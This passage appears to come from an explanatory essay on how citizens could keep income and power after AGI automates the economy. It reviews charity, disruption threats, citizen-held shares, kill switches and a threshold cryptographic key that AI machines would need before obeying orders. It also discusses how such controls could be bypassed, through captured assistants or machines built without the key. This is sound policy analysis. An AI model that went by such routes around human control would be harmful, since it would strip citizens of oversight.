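In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris 2024), Shulman, a researcher, estimated how large an automated economy might become. He calculated that the sunlight reaching the Earth could power the equivalent of 50,000 human brains for every person alive. At today's wages for skilled work, their output would be worth more than $50 billion a year per person. Paying everyone $40,000 a year would take less than a millionth of that. Work so plentiful would sell for much less than it does today, so the $50 billion isn't a forecast of anyone's income. But it suggests that owners could pay for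 a decent life for everyone with a tiny part of what they had.

Some rulers haven't shared even when it would have cost them little. The ruling circle in Equatorial Guinea could have paid for clinics out of its oil money and mostly didn't. Owners who care about their rank may also resent giving away even small amounts, because in an AK economy every dollar given away could have bought more machines. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn the same return, but one gives away 1% of her wealth every year. After 50 years, she has about 40% less than the other. If wealth brings power, the least generous owners gradually gain control.

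Countries face similar pressure. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a state which taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind states that didn't, even before any capital moved abroad. Charity could still prevent starvation, since that would take very little money. People couldn't rely on it for anything more, because they could do nothing if the owners changed their minds.

### Power to disrupt

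Workers can bargain because production stops without them. Trammell and Patel point out that the ability to destroy things can also give people power, and that this kind of power might remain widespread after automation. They give the extreme example of a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him a hundred thousand dollars a year. They don't recommend this, but they think a society could find ways to give people enough power to demand a say without letting them cause a catastrophe. They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit as a by-product, and when it disappeared, people started going to the gym.

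A strike works only if thousands of people agree to it, so it usually reflects a grievance that many share. But one person can release a virus, so whether it happens depends on the most reckless person. Governments would have good reason to take such weapons away from everyone, but they could also use the surveillance this requires against peaceful protest.

New weapons have shifted power before. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine recount that bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large armies, and economic inequality fell as power spread. Cheap drones could also spread power if anyone could build them, but would be more likely to concentrate it if they depended on chips, factories and AI models that a few organisations controlled. Drago and Laine expect drones to protect the state against armed uprisings.

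### Making the promise hard to break

A society could also try to make the payments difficult or expensive to stop. The arrangements below differ mainly in who could undo them.

| Device | Who could undo it | What it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rule in the constitution | Legislators or judges, or anyone who takes control of the state | Votes, while elections still count |
| Shares held by every citizen | A government that cancels the shares, or managers who move profits elsewhere | Trust in everybody's property, including the large owners' |
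| Switches on the citizens' own machines | Whoever repairs or replaces the machines | Lost output until new machines are running |
| A control key divided among citizens | Whoever can build machines that ignore it | A second set of machines, built in secret or by force |

A constitutional rule could pay people a fixed percentage of machine income each year. While elections still count, repealing it would require the 990 to vote against their own incomes. The rule would mainly protect them from a government that was short of money, like the one that cut Alaska's dividend. It would give them little protection from someone who had stopped holding elections. The 2000 model assumes that nobody can take the vote away from people who have it, but Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, note that many Latin American coups aimed specifically to reduce redistribution.

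Carvalho therefore wants to protect the political system. He proposes choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils and juries. Rich donors couldn't pick these legislators in advance, though they could still try to buy their votes afterwards. The legislators might also know less about government. He also wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy one person controls. In his example, an investor buys 51% of a large company, which buys 51% of ten smaller ones, each of which does the same. The investor then controls companies worth $300 billion with a stake of $90 billion.

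Private promises are easier to break. Drago and Laine reported in 2025 that OpenAI, which was originally designed to share profits above certain limits with the world, was restructuring to remove those limits.

Shares held by citizens are harder to take away than payments, because a government would have to cancel people's legal titles to them. Large owners hold the same kind of title, so they have a selfish reason to object. Trammell and Ho add that citizens could vote as shareholders without going through the state, and that company rules could let small shareholders veto certain changes. But courts can enforce a title only if the machines obey the courts, and *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control access to the AI.

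People might also undervalue this protection. Someone who keeps her shares helps prevent a few owners from dominating everyone, so her neighbours benefit too. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership would protect even people without guns. Each sale slightly weakens everyone else's position, which is a reason to limit sales even by people who manage their money well.

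A kill switch would let citizens physically direct, shut down or destroy the machines they own. Trammell and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, use it as an extreme example of direct control and warn of "immense risks" if a society did it badly. They liken switching off machines to going on strike.

The comparison works only if other people need those machines. When workers strike, the owner's factory stands idle. Suppose everyone in the example economy has an equal part of 40% of the machines, and the 990 switch theirs off for a month. They lose about 3.3 million, while the ten main owners, whose machines keep running, may lose nothing. Even if the 990 destroyed their machines, the remaining 60% could grow back to the original total in under four years at the untaxed growth rate of 15.2%. Citizens would have more power if they owned something every other machine relied on,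 such as the electricity grid, but the main owners would then have a reason to build their own power stations.

*The benevolence of the butcher* suggests giving each citizen a piece of a cryptographic key, a secret code that would apply to all the machines. The AI would accept no orders without it. A large group should be able to freeze the country, but no single person should. If there were 1,000 citizens and an order needed pieces from any 501 of them, 500 people could block it by refusing. If it needed 900, 101 people could block it.

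Nobody could examine every order, so most people would probably let an AI assistant approve them. Whoever controlled the assistants would then control the key. People might also sell their pieces of the key or hand them over under threat. The key would protect citizens only in countries that adopted it, because an owner elsewhere could build machines without one. The essay proposes introducing the key before anyone has a large stock of machines that work without the citizens' consent.
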